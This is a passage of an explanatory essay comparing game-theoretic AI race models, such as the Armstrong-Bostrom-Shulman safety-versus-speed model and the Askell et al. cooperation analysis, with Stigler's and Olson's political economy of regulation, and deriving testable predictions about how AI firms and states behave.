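# Race models and the political economy of technology in early AI governance

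## What are the two ways of explaining competition in AI?

AI governance is the study of the institutions, incentives and rules under which people build and use artificial intelligence. It grew into a research field between about 2013 and 2020, and much of its early work described AI development as a race in which companies or countries each want to build a powerful system first and can go faster by spending less on safety. Economists and political scientists had already spent decades developing a different account of how companies and governments deal with new technologies, called the political economy of technology. They study who gains from a technology, who writes the rules for it and how governments try to establish their own industries. The two accounts often lead to different expectations about the same companies and governments.

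### The early field and its fears

Much of the early research came from the University of Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute, a centre there for studying large-scale risks to humanity, lists a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman among its papers on AI governance. In the model, competing teams trade safety for speed. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside the institute in 2018. According to GovAI, it succeeded two smaller groups, one at Yale from 2016 and one at Oxford from 2017, and became an independent non-profit in 2021.

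The field's other main home was OpenAI, an AI developer that was then a non-profit research company. Its policy staff wrote papers and spoke to legislators. For example, Jack Clark (2018), its strategy and communications director, testified on AI policy to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives.

These researchers feared fairly specific disasters. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, named four: lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman systems at odds with human values, and a slow erosion of values as everyone adapts to competition. The abstract of Dafoe's Stanford talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), singles out an international arms race as the dynamic to overcome. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) might become "a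 competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious rival came close to building such a system first. This promise suggests that OpenAI's leaders saw the race itself as a large part of the danger.

### A game between two laboratories

Game theory was the natural tool for people with this worry. It is the mathematics of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. A game needs players, at least two strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each possible outcome. The payoffs below are from the prisoners' dilemma in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, with two AI laboratories in place of the prisoners. The first number in each pair is Lab A's payoff, and the second is Lab B's.

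| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 2 points from being careful and 3 from rushing. If Lab B rushes, Lab A gets 0 from being careful, because it loses the race, and 1 from rushing. Lab A therefore gains one point by rushing whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So both rush and get 1 point each, although each would have got 2 if both had been careful.

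Both labs rushing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If one lab switched to caution alone, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual caution is not an equilibrium, because either lab could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by rushing. An equilibrium is stable in this narrow sense, but it is not necessarily good for the players or the public.

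The situation is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. This definition is close to the one in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper from OpenAI. The paper deliberately loosens an older definition, which requires that refusing to cooperate be the better choice regardless of what others do. If each 3 in the table is replaced with a 1, so that rushing past a careful rival brings nothing extra, mutual caution also becomes an equilibrium. Lab A then does better by being careful whenever it thinks the chance that Lab B will be careful is above one half. Two labs that distrust each other can still both end up rushing, but only under the looser definition is this a collective action problem. Trust would solve it, but would not help players facing the original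 table.

In a race to the bottom, each rival lowers its standards because the others do, until all are worse off. Askell and colleagues describe a version in which one company cuts its spending on safety, security and testing to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others make cuts too. The companies finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier products, and in the extreme case the winner gains almost nothing by winning.

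Drug companies also gain a lot from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't behave like this because regulation, liability law and customers have made unsafe products expensive in older industries, which raises the "bottom". If a government fined any lab that rushed, and the fine lowered the lab's payoff in the table by 1.5 points, rushing would yield 1.5 against a careful rival and minus 0.5 against a rushing one. Caution would still yield 2 and 0, making it the better choice in both cases. A rule of this kind creates a safety floor, a minimum level of safety for every developer, and a large enough fine removes the dilemma.

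This is easy in theory, but someone has to write the rule, set the size of the fine and decide whom it covers, and the labs have a stake in those decisions.

### How industries shape rules and states build industries

The political economy of technology is the study of how interests, institutions and state power shape which technologies people build, who builds them and under what rules. Part of it concerns how industries influence governments. In a landmark 1971 paper, *The theory of economic regulation*, the Chicago economist George Stigler proposed to analyse regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. The state can take money, forbid activities and keep newcomers out of a market, and any industry could use those powers to its advantage.

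Stigler's example was the American limits on oil imports, which by his figures cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that a cash subsidy of only $2.5 billion would have pleased the industry equally well, at less cost to everyone else. But existing refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every new refinery that opened to collect it, whereas the import quotas protected the firms already there. Those firms gained a rent, which is income above what a competitive market would pay, often obtained through a rule, a subsidy or a protected position.

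Regulatory capture means steering regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. Almost all later writers on capture cite Stigler's article on economic regulation, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. Capture need not involve bribes. Voters have little reason to study an obscure quota that costs each of them a few dollars, while a handful of firms have millions at stake and can afford to organise. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that compact groups overcome collective action problems more easily than large, scattered ones.

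Both approaches use the idea of a collective action problem, but for nearly opposite purposes. The OpenAI researchers hoped that AI companies would learn to act together on safety, while Stigler argued that companies that have learned to act together are the ones that get favours from the state at the public's expense. In principle, the same trade association could coordinate its members on safety and also win them such favours.

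Other scholars of political economy study the opposite influence, that of governments on industries. Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries or technologies a country develops, such as a subsidy for chip factories or a tariff that protects a new car industry. Whether it works depends on the institutions around it. A new laboratory needs engineers trained at universities, and a firm with a good design still needs a bank or ministry willing to wait ten years for its money. This network of firms, universities, agencies, finance and rules, through which a country creates and spreads technology, is called its national innovation system.

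In practice, state building and lobbying are hard to distinguish. The US government paid domestic airlines $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, and Stigler remarks that they received the money even if they carried no mail. The subsidies were probably partly a state effort to nurture an aviation industry and partly a rent collected by the airlines.

### Where the accounts disagree

The two approaches differ most visibly over who the actors are. A race model treats a firm or a state as one player with one set of payoffs. This simplification is defensible, but real organisations contain groups with different interests. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade Americans that the launch mattered little. Within months, as Dafoe recounts, public opinion had pushed Washington to reorganise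 its technology policy anyway. The United States had no single preference that a modeller could have assigned to it. Industries are divided too. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms carried more weight in politics than in the market. Political economists can also group actors too coarsely. Carrigan and Coglianese fault Stigler for hardly distinguishing legislators from agency officials, who have different reasons to please an industry.

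A second difference is what the actors want. In a race model, they want to finish ahead, and the payoffs represent how much they care about it. Askell and colleagues often analyse companies as if profit were their only motive, though they consider this implausible and use it as a worst case. They also warn that treating companies this way can make it come true. Political economists consider a wider range of motives, including protection from newcomers, public money, votes and bureaucratic budgets. Being first is one of several ways to get these things. A firm may welcome an expensive rule if the rule costs its rivals more, a preference that the two-by-two table cannot represent.

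The deepest disagreement is over where the rules come from. The fine example doesn't explain the origin of the fine. Askell and colleagues describe market forces, regulation and liability as mechanisms "operating outside of the AI industry", and treat safety rules mainly as corrections of market failure, though they concede in a footnote that governments' real motives are usually more complicated. They also recognize that industries sometimes regulate themselves to head off government regulation, and that AI companies could move abroad to escape national rules, but these observations play only a small part in their analysis. They would have been central for Stigler, whose main thesis is that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". OpenAI had sent a director to testify before Congress a year before its researchers described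 regulation as operating outside the industry. Testimony is far from regulatory capture, but it is a way for a company to influence the rules that apply to it.

The approaches also rest on different kinds of evidence. The conclusions of a game-theoretic model follow from its assumptions by deduction, so researchers can use observations only to check whether the assumed payoffs resemble those of real companies and whether companies act as the model implies. Political economists draw on laws, budgets, lobbying records and comparisons between places. Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found them stricter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks took most business from railways. The most obvious explanation is that the railways got the rules they wanted. Carrigan and Coglianese relay another explanation, that the states were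 protecting public safety, because sparsely populated states have both longer railway hauls and emptier roads, on which heavy trucks endanger fewer people. Showing that a group benefited from a rule is therefore not enough to show that the group caused it.

### How to compare their predictions fairly

Both approaches are flexible enough to explain almost anything afterwards. If two labs are careful when the model predicted they would rush, a game theorist can change the payoffs and say the labs must have valued safety more than the model assumed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports critics' complaint that, without limits on such changes, nobody can hold the theory to any prediction. Political economists have even more room, because nearly every rule benefits somebody, and they can explain the rule by pointing to whoever benefits. Within a decade or so of Stigler's article, the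 United States deregulated airlines and trucking, removing barriers to entry that industries were supposed to want under his theory. It also passed environmental rules that industry opposed. Economists extended the theory to cover deregulation only after it had happened, though the extension may well be correct.

Philosophers of science call this accommodation, or fitting a theory to known facts, and contrast it with prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds a guess about the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory of the 100 tosses, yet most people would trust only the second person about the last one, because that person evidently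 has a method that works. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the problem to overfitting, in which a theory shaped too closely to past data also fits accidents that will not recur.

A comparison of race models with political economy therefore has to take its predictions only from theories and texts available before 2021, and check them against what firms and states did up to December 2026. It also has to distinguish predictions about AI that were published at the time from those derived today by applying an old theory to a case its author never considered. Stigler wrote about trucks and oil, so much of what his theory implies for AI firms is derived, and anyone who derives it in 2026 already knows what happened. This gives political economy an unearned advantage, so a derived prediction that comes true should count for less than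 a published one.

A derived prediction should still count for something. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impress mainly the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes held that the date of a hypothesis adds nothing to its support. Keynes cared whether there were grounds for the hypothesis apart from the facts it fits. This suggests a workable standard for derived predictions. Each must follow from a premise stated in a pre-2021 text, together with facts known by the end of 2020, and nobody may adjust the payoffs or the list of interested parties in light of later events. If a theory implies that firms will seek four kinds of favour and they sought only two, the other two count as misses.

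A prediction can be graded only if some possible outcome would have counted against it, so "companies will pursue their interests" cannot be graded. An outcome that both approaches led people to expect is no reason to prefer either. Conditional predictions need particular care, because the early race literature is full of them. Askell and colleagues explicitly declined to forecast and instead analysed pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If companies raced and the advantage was real, their reasoning passes a test. If there was no such advantage, calm behaviour would not refute them, and a race to the bottom would need some other explanation.

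## How do the race models work, and what do they predict?

Most of the formal race reasoning in early AI governance comes from three works: a short mathematical model from Oxford, a computer simulation by a group of evolutionary game theorists, and the OpenAI paper on cooperation. They share the idea that safety work slows developers down and the fastest developer wins a prize, but they differ on what makes a race dangerous and what would reduce the danger.

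### A contest between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

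A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. A second quantity, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains only one point, while the teams' skill levels range over ten points. If µ is 0.5, any team can overtake all the others by being reckless.

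In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams are all in the same position, they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team now cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to a rival is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the cut brings in ε × es/µ. It also has a cost. The team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

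es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the formula gives a value of 1 or higher, and the teams choose full safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, a team at s = 0.9 that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.0045 from a better chance of winning and loses 0.002 from the added risk of disaster, so it makes the cut. All five teams keep cutting until they reach s = 0.4, where the gain has also shrunk to 0.002 and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. With only two teams, the gain and loss already balance at s = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. The gain from a cut at a given safety level doesn't depend on the number of teams, but the loss is smaller with more teams because the added risk affects a team only if it wins, and each team wins less often.

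### Why knowing more can make the race worse

In the second version of the model, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. Its equilibrium safety level is s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1 this is x/n, so if there are two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. Weak teams take large risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

In the third version, every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the second team, and s the leader's safety level. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of only about s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected utility is (1 − e)s. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being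 overtaken. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 over a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk. When teams know only their own capability, and µ is at most en − e + 1, the risk is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

and when all capabilities are public, and µ is at least e, it is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ)

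For e = 1 and µ = 2 the results are as follows.

| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 |
| Their own capability | 1/3 (0.333) | 0.667 |
| Everyone's capability | 5/12 (0.417) | 0.672 |

Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information". A team that knows it is weak has a special reason to gamble, as does a leader that sees a rival close behind, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has none. But in this example, the number of teams matters much more than what they know. With five teams, the risk is already 60 percent without this information, which adds only about seven percentage points.

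As skill matters more, public knowledge becomes riskier relative to private knowledge. When capabilities are private, the most capable team still wins, and it takes risks only if every team is weak. The probability of this falls roughly as 1/µⁿ as µ grows. When capabilities are public, a close second-place team is enough to make the winner take risks, and the probability of this falls only as 1/µ. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 1.3 percent with private knowledge and 9.7 percent with public knowledge.

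There is an exception when both µ and enmity are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 50 percent if no team knows any team's capability, 78 percent if each team knows only its own, and 67 percent if all capabilities are public. The range of capabilities is so narrow that every possible winner is weak, and with private knowledge they all take risks. With public knowledge, a leader can be careful even when its lead is small, because its rival doesn't mind losing very much.

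Private knowledge also produces an exception to the rule that more teams raise the risk. At e = 1 and µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that merging teams was usually the most helpful step, along with building trust between nations and groups.

### How much of this survives in later models?

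Some of the 2013 model's simplifications affect its results. The team with the best score always wins. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that disaster hurts every firm equally. Teams choose once and can't react afterward. They also can't raise their capability by hiring people or buying computers, which is most of what real AI companies do to get ahead.

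Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the race. In their two-state model, a better score improves a state's odds of winning, and it improves them more when the race is more decisive. In an indecisive race, cutting corners gains little, so states stay careful. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races, and is safer in less decisive ones. The 2013 result about public knowledge is therefore a special case. The result that teams are safest when they know nothing is more robust.

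Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, perhaps hoping the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The case fits the model's prediction for a state that thinks it is weak and can't see its rival's true position, although a few historical cases picked as illustrations are a weak test of the model.

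Later models let firms act over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, note that Armstrong's model cannot address observation or coordination because everyone moves once. In their model, two firms keep developing until they decide to stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. They race when the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high, and in between either can happen. Contrary to the 2013 warning about information, hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm with secret progress can build up a lead before its rival can respond.

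The effect of the number of competitors seems more robust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites recent work by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. These later models cannot supply predictions for a test that starts in 2021, but they indicate which older predictions depend on fragile assumptions.

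### Short races and long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, took a different approach. They divided the race into W rounds. In every round developers share a small benefit b from the products they have built so far, and whoever finishes the last round gets a large prize B. Two developers compete at a time. A safe developer pays a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a speed s above 1. (In this model s means speed, not safety.)

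Developers that ignore safety face two risks. The first is a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. This happens with probability p_r if the developer always ignores safety, and with proportionally lower probability if it does so only part of the time. The second is that somebody finds out about the unsafe work, which happens with probability p_fo in each round and leaves the developer with no earnings for that round.

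Developers in the model follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or a conditional one that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who, rather than calculating their best choice, tend to imitate whoever is doing better and occasionally try a strategy at random. They then recorded which strategies took over.

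In a short race, the prize is far larger than any other amount in the model. In one of the paper's examples, a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds is worth 100 per round, compared with an ordinary benefit of 4. The two thresholds that organise the paper's results follow from simple arithmetic if the small amounts are left out.

Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, which gives each of them B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish s times faster and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p_r, so each gets (1 − p_r)sB/(2W). The safe pair does better if

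p_r > 1 − 1/s

This shows what would be best for the developers jointly, but not what they will do. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − p_r)sB/W per round, and the safe one gets practically nothing. Imitation favours the strategy that does better on average against an even mix of both types. Adding up the two cases gives B/(2W) for safe development and three times (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) for unsafe development, so safety spreads only if

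p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, which divide the range into three zones. Above 0.78, in what Han and colleagues call the compliance zone, a setback is so likely that developers are careful even without a rule. Below 0.33, in the innovation zone, they take risks and are jointly better off for it. In the dilemma zone between the two, they would all do better by being safe but end up being unsafe. A rule that enforces safety helps only in this zone. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, so the dilemma zone covers most of the range.

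Neither threshold depends on p_fo. A developer that gets caught loses one round's benefit, which is at most 4 in the example, while the prize is worth 100 per round. Inspectors who can find unsafe work but can't affect the prize therefore have almost no influence on a short race. The conditional strategy doesn't help either, because a developer that plays safe in even the first round loses the lead.

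In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter, so the ordinary benefits determine which strategy is better. The first threshold now depends on detection instead of speed. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, developers are jointly better off being safe only if the setback probability, p_r, is above 0.5. If inspectors catch unsafe work half the time, that threshold falls to 0.33. The long race also has the opposite dilemma. Without detection, the conditional strategy beats the unsafe one once p_r passes 0.25, so between 0.25 and 0.5 developers are more careful than their joint interest requires. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in that range.

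That advice rests on a measure of social welfare that includes only the developers' average payoff. In an extension, a setback also hurts the rival developer, but harm to anyone outside the race is still not counted. The innovation zone is therefore a region where recklessness is good for AI developers, and the measure doesn't show whether other people would benefit too.

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models what happens when safe developers can punish unsafe ones, for example by reporting them to the press or refusing to share research. Punishment slows the unsafe developer and, to some degree, the punisher. If it is strong enough to stop an unsafe rival, safe behaviour can prevail throughout the dilemma zone. Under other conditions, punishment suppresses useful innovation.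 Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid this problem in several of the scenarios studied.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants played a version of this race in which unsafe moves advanced them 1.5 steps instead of 1. The maximum probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent. Play did not differ significantly between 60 and 90 percent, although the original model's 78 percent threshold lies between them and would suggest clearly safer play at 90. The payoffs differed from the original model's, so its thresholds do not carry over exactly. Participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind played unsafe more often than those who were ahead. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned comparisons had failed, so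 they need repeating. If they hold up, the general idea of a race to the bottom describes people better than the precise thresholds do.

### When would rivals cooperate?

The OpenAI paper has no equilibrium to solve for. Askell and colleagues start from a two-by-two game like the one between Lab A and Lab B and ask what would make caution the better choice. Let p be the probability that Lab A gives to Lab B being careful. Call Lab A's payoffs a if both are careful, b if only Lab A is, c if only Lab B is, and d if neither is. Lab A should be careful if

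p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Their five factors are the five quantities in this inequality. Cooperation becomes more likely with high trust (a higher p), shared upside (a higher a), low exposure (a higher b, so a lab loses less by being careful alone), low advantage (a lower c, so a lab gains less by exploiting a careful rival) and shared downside (a lower d, so mutual recklessness does more harm). In the version of the game where rushing past a careful rival brings nothing extra, Lab A had to think that Lab B was more than 50 percent likely to be careful. If b rises from 0 to 0.5, that threshold falls to about 33 percent.

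OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for a wider audience, gives everyday examples. Makers of USB connectors gain little by ignoring the standard, because their products would fit almost nothing. Electronics firms could not sell in the European Union unless they stopped using lead solder, so a firm that complied had little to fear from one that didn't. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear companies set up and funded a private inspectorate, because another accident anywhere would have hurt all of them.

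Askell and colleagues then propose four strategies for AI companies: correcting false beliefs about the risks and about rivals' intentions, doing joint research on safety, opening up development to outside oversight, and rewarding high standards while penalising low ones. The third conflicts with Armstrong's warning about information less than it seems to, because the two papers largely concern different kinds of knowledge. A company can show how it tests its systems without revealing how close it is to the next breakthrough. In practice the two are hard to separate, since rivals can use a detailed safety report on an unreleased system to judge how good the system is. Armstrong and colleagues also recognised that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

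Askell and colleagues call law and customers the most plausible explanation for why drug companies don't race to the bottom, but they mention others. Building a large lead may not be the best strategy in a technology race, or some unidentified factor may discourage corner-cutting and would do the same in AI. In either case, there would be less reason to fear a race in AI.

They also doubt the size of the prize. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development might also be an endless race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead and nobody ever wins. Companies in such a race are still under pressure to hurry while they are close to each other. But endless races tend to turn into monopolies, and a leader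 far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed. If progress comes in sudden leaps, a single advance could put a company years ahead, and markets and courts would react too slowly to restrain it.

### Would racing firms welcome a safety rule?

Race models differ fairly sharply from Stigler's view of industry in what they imply about regulation. In Armstrong's model with no information and e = 1, a team gets something only if it wins and its AI works. When all n teams choose the same safety level s, the probability of that is s/n, so each team's expected payoff rises with s. With five teams and µ = 2, the teams settle at s = 0.4 and each has an expected payoff of 0.08. A rule that forces every team up to 0.9 raises the payoff to 0.18, because each team still has a one in five chance of winning but the winner's AI is more than twice as likely to work.

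No team can raise its payoff by slowing down alone. If one of the five moved to 0.9 while the others stayed at 0.4, its payoff would fall from 0.08 to about 0.04, because it would hardly ever win. A firm should therefore refuse to slow down by itself but want a law that slows everyone down. It should also prefer a strict law to a weak one, since the payoff keeps rising until s reaches 1.

The rule becomes less attractive as more rivals are exempt from it, though perhaps more slowly than one would think. The same equations give these payoffs for a floor of 0.9 when the exempt teams choose the safety level that suits them best.

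| Exempt teams (out of five) | Payoff of each covered team | Payoff of each exempt team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | none exempt |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 5 (no rule) | none covered | 0.08 |

The covered teams are better off than with no rule until four of the five teams escape it. In this model, then, one foreign competitor beyond the law's reach is not a good reason to oppose the rule. But each covered team would do even better if it became exempt, so the race model, like Stigler's account, predicts that firms will ask for exemptions. Such requests therefore can't help us choose between the two. The useful evidence is what firms say about a strict rule with no exemptions. Racing firms that fear a disaster should support it, whereas a firm in Stigler's account would judge the rule by what it costs the firm and its competitors.

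This prediction assumes that safety only slows firms down, which leaves out legal fees and inspectors who misunderstand the technology. It also assumes that firms agree on how dangerous their work is. A firm that considered its product harmless would see the rule only as a burden, so the prediction applies best to firms that have themselves warned of catastrophe.

Who gains from a rule requiring full safety also depends on what firms know about their positions. If everyone knows the ranking and e = 1, the leader gets the entire benefit, and the others get nothing with or without the rule. With milder enmity, everyone gains something. For example, in the limit where the Emery-Xu model matches Armstrong's, a leader ahead by 0.3 with e = 0.5 can expect a payoff of 0.6, and its rival 0.3. Full safety would raise these payoffs to 1 and 0.5.

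Askell and colleagues came close to predicting that AI companies would lobby for strict laws. They argued that companies in a collective action problem should be willing to invest in mechanisms for cooperation, up to the value of what they would gain from cooperating. OpenAI's summary adds that airlines as a whole benefit commercially because governments are vigilant about safety. Neither text makes the prediction itself, but it follows from premises that were all available by 2019.

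In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2020) recommend instead that governments use taxes on AI and government purchasing to shrink the winner's reward, raise the amount of research needed to compete and encourage cooperation. A higher barrier to entry seems helpful if the danger comes from having too many racers, but Stigler would have seen it as protection for the firms already in the market.

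### Do states race in the same way?

The early models apply to states with almost no changes, because a "team" can be anything with a capability and a wish to win. A state that behaves like one of these teams will relax when it is far ahead, cut corners when a hostile rival is close, and refuse to hold back alone. Consistent with this, Askell and colleagues mention that some parties had cited the difficulty of monitoring autonomous weapons as a reason not to accept strict rules on them.

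Later writers disagree about whether states are really in a prisoners' dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that people have overestimated the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives governments a choice between pausing and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. In that model, a state that has fallen behind holds off until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or its own abilities are limited. The dispute is largely about payoffs, which race models assume and so cannot settle: how bad it would be to come second, how likely a disaster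 is, and whether governments believe the answers.

### Predictions to test

The following predictions are based on texts written before 2021. The first three and the sixth closely follow those texts, and the others are derived from them.

1. A firm with a close rival will take less care than one with a comfortable lead. This follows from the formula s = Δ/e in Armstrong's model and assumes that firms know roughly where they stand and that finishing first is worth a lot. Leaders with wide leads who cut corners just as much would count against it.

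2. Safety will get worse as more serious competitors enter. The assumptions are that newcomers are as hostile to the others as existing firms are and that cutting safety really saves time. The prediction is weakest where firms keep their capabilities secret and skill matters much more than haste.

3. When one firm visibly lowers its standards, its competitors will lower theirs. Askell and colleagues expect this as long as a moderate first-mover advantage exists and law, liability and customers do not hold standards up from outside. If rivals keep their standards and advertise them, the prediction fails.

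4. Firms that fear a disaster will support a strict safety floor that binds all or nearly all their rivals, will prefer it to a weak one, and will refuse to adopt the same standard alone. This assumes that the main cost of safety is lost time. Steady opposition to strict general rules by firms that warn of catastrophe would be the clearest evidence against a pure race model.

5. If firms believe that the decisive prize is near, monitoring and disclosure will change their behaviour little unless the penalty reaches the prize itself, for example by blocking a product's release. In a long race with modest rewards, monitoring will matter a good deal. This is the implication of Han's thresholds, and it assumes that getting caught costs a developer only its current income.

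6. Firms will set up shared standards, joint safety research or bodies that inspect their members, and will do so more readily when they trust each other and when one firm's accident would damage all of them. The assumption is that they see more to gain from cooperation than from exploiting each other's caution.

7. States will loosen safety rules for their own developers when a hostile state seems close behind, and will tighten them when their lead looks secure. Here the model treats a government and its companies as a single player that wants above all to finish first.

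8. States will reject restraint that binds only themselves but accept limits that also bind their rivals, if they can check that the rivals comply. This assumes that governments regard an AI disaster as a danger to themselves and not only as a problem for the other side.

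## What do theories of lobbying and regulatory capture predict about AI firms?

Race models take a safety rule as given. Economists and political scientists who study lobbying ask how the rule came about, including who paid for the campaign behind it and who was unaware of it. Their main works date from 1965 to 2014. None concerns AI, so any predictions about AI firms are inferred from them.

### Why a few firms out-organise the public

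Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers $2 a year and brings four firms $50 million each. If the rule is defeated, each consumer saves $2 whether or not they helped, so hardly anyone campaigns, even if all 100 million agree that the rule is bad. But any one of the firms could pay for a $10 million lobbying campaign alone and still come out $40 million ahead. Olson called groups like these four firms "privileged".

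Large groups can organise if they offer members something that outsiders don't get. The Farm Bureau outlasted a series of short-lived American farmers' movements partly because its members got priority access to a government-funded farming adviser. Its political power was a by-product of offering this benefit. In small groups, the problem is instead that the biggest member, which has the most at stake, tends to pay for the others. About 5 percent of the National Association of Manufacturers' members contributed about half of its money.

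Olson argued that a single industry can often get a tariff or a tax loophole because nobody else has organised around the question, but that business as a whole does not always win. Business as a whole is as hard to organise as any other large group, and on national questions it faces unions and professions that have also organised. Olson noted that it had failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws.

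By the end of 2020 there were only a few leading AI developers, and some had very rich backers. Google owned DeepMind, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Olson's reasoning implies that these developers would lobby effectively on technical questions about AI, but less effectively once AI became a national dispute about jobs.

### What industries ask for

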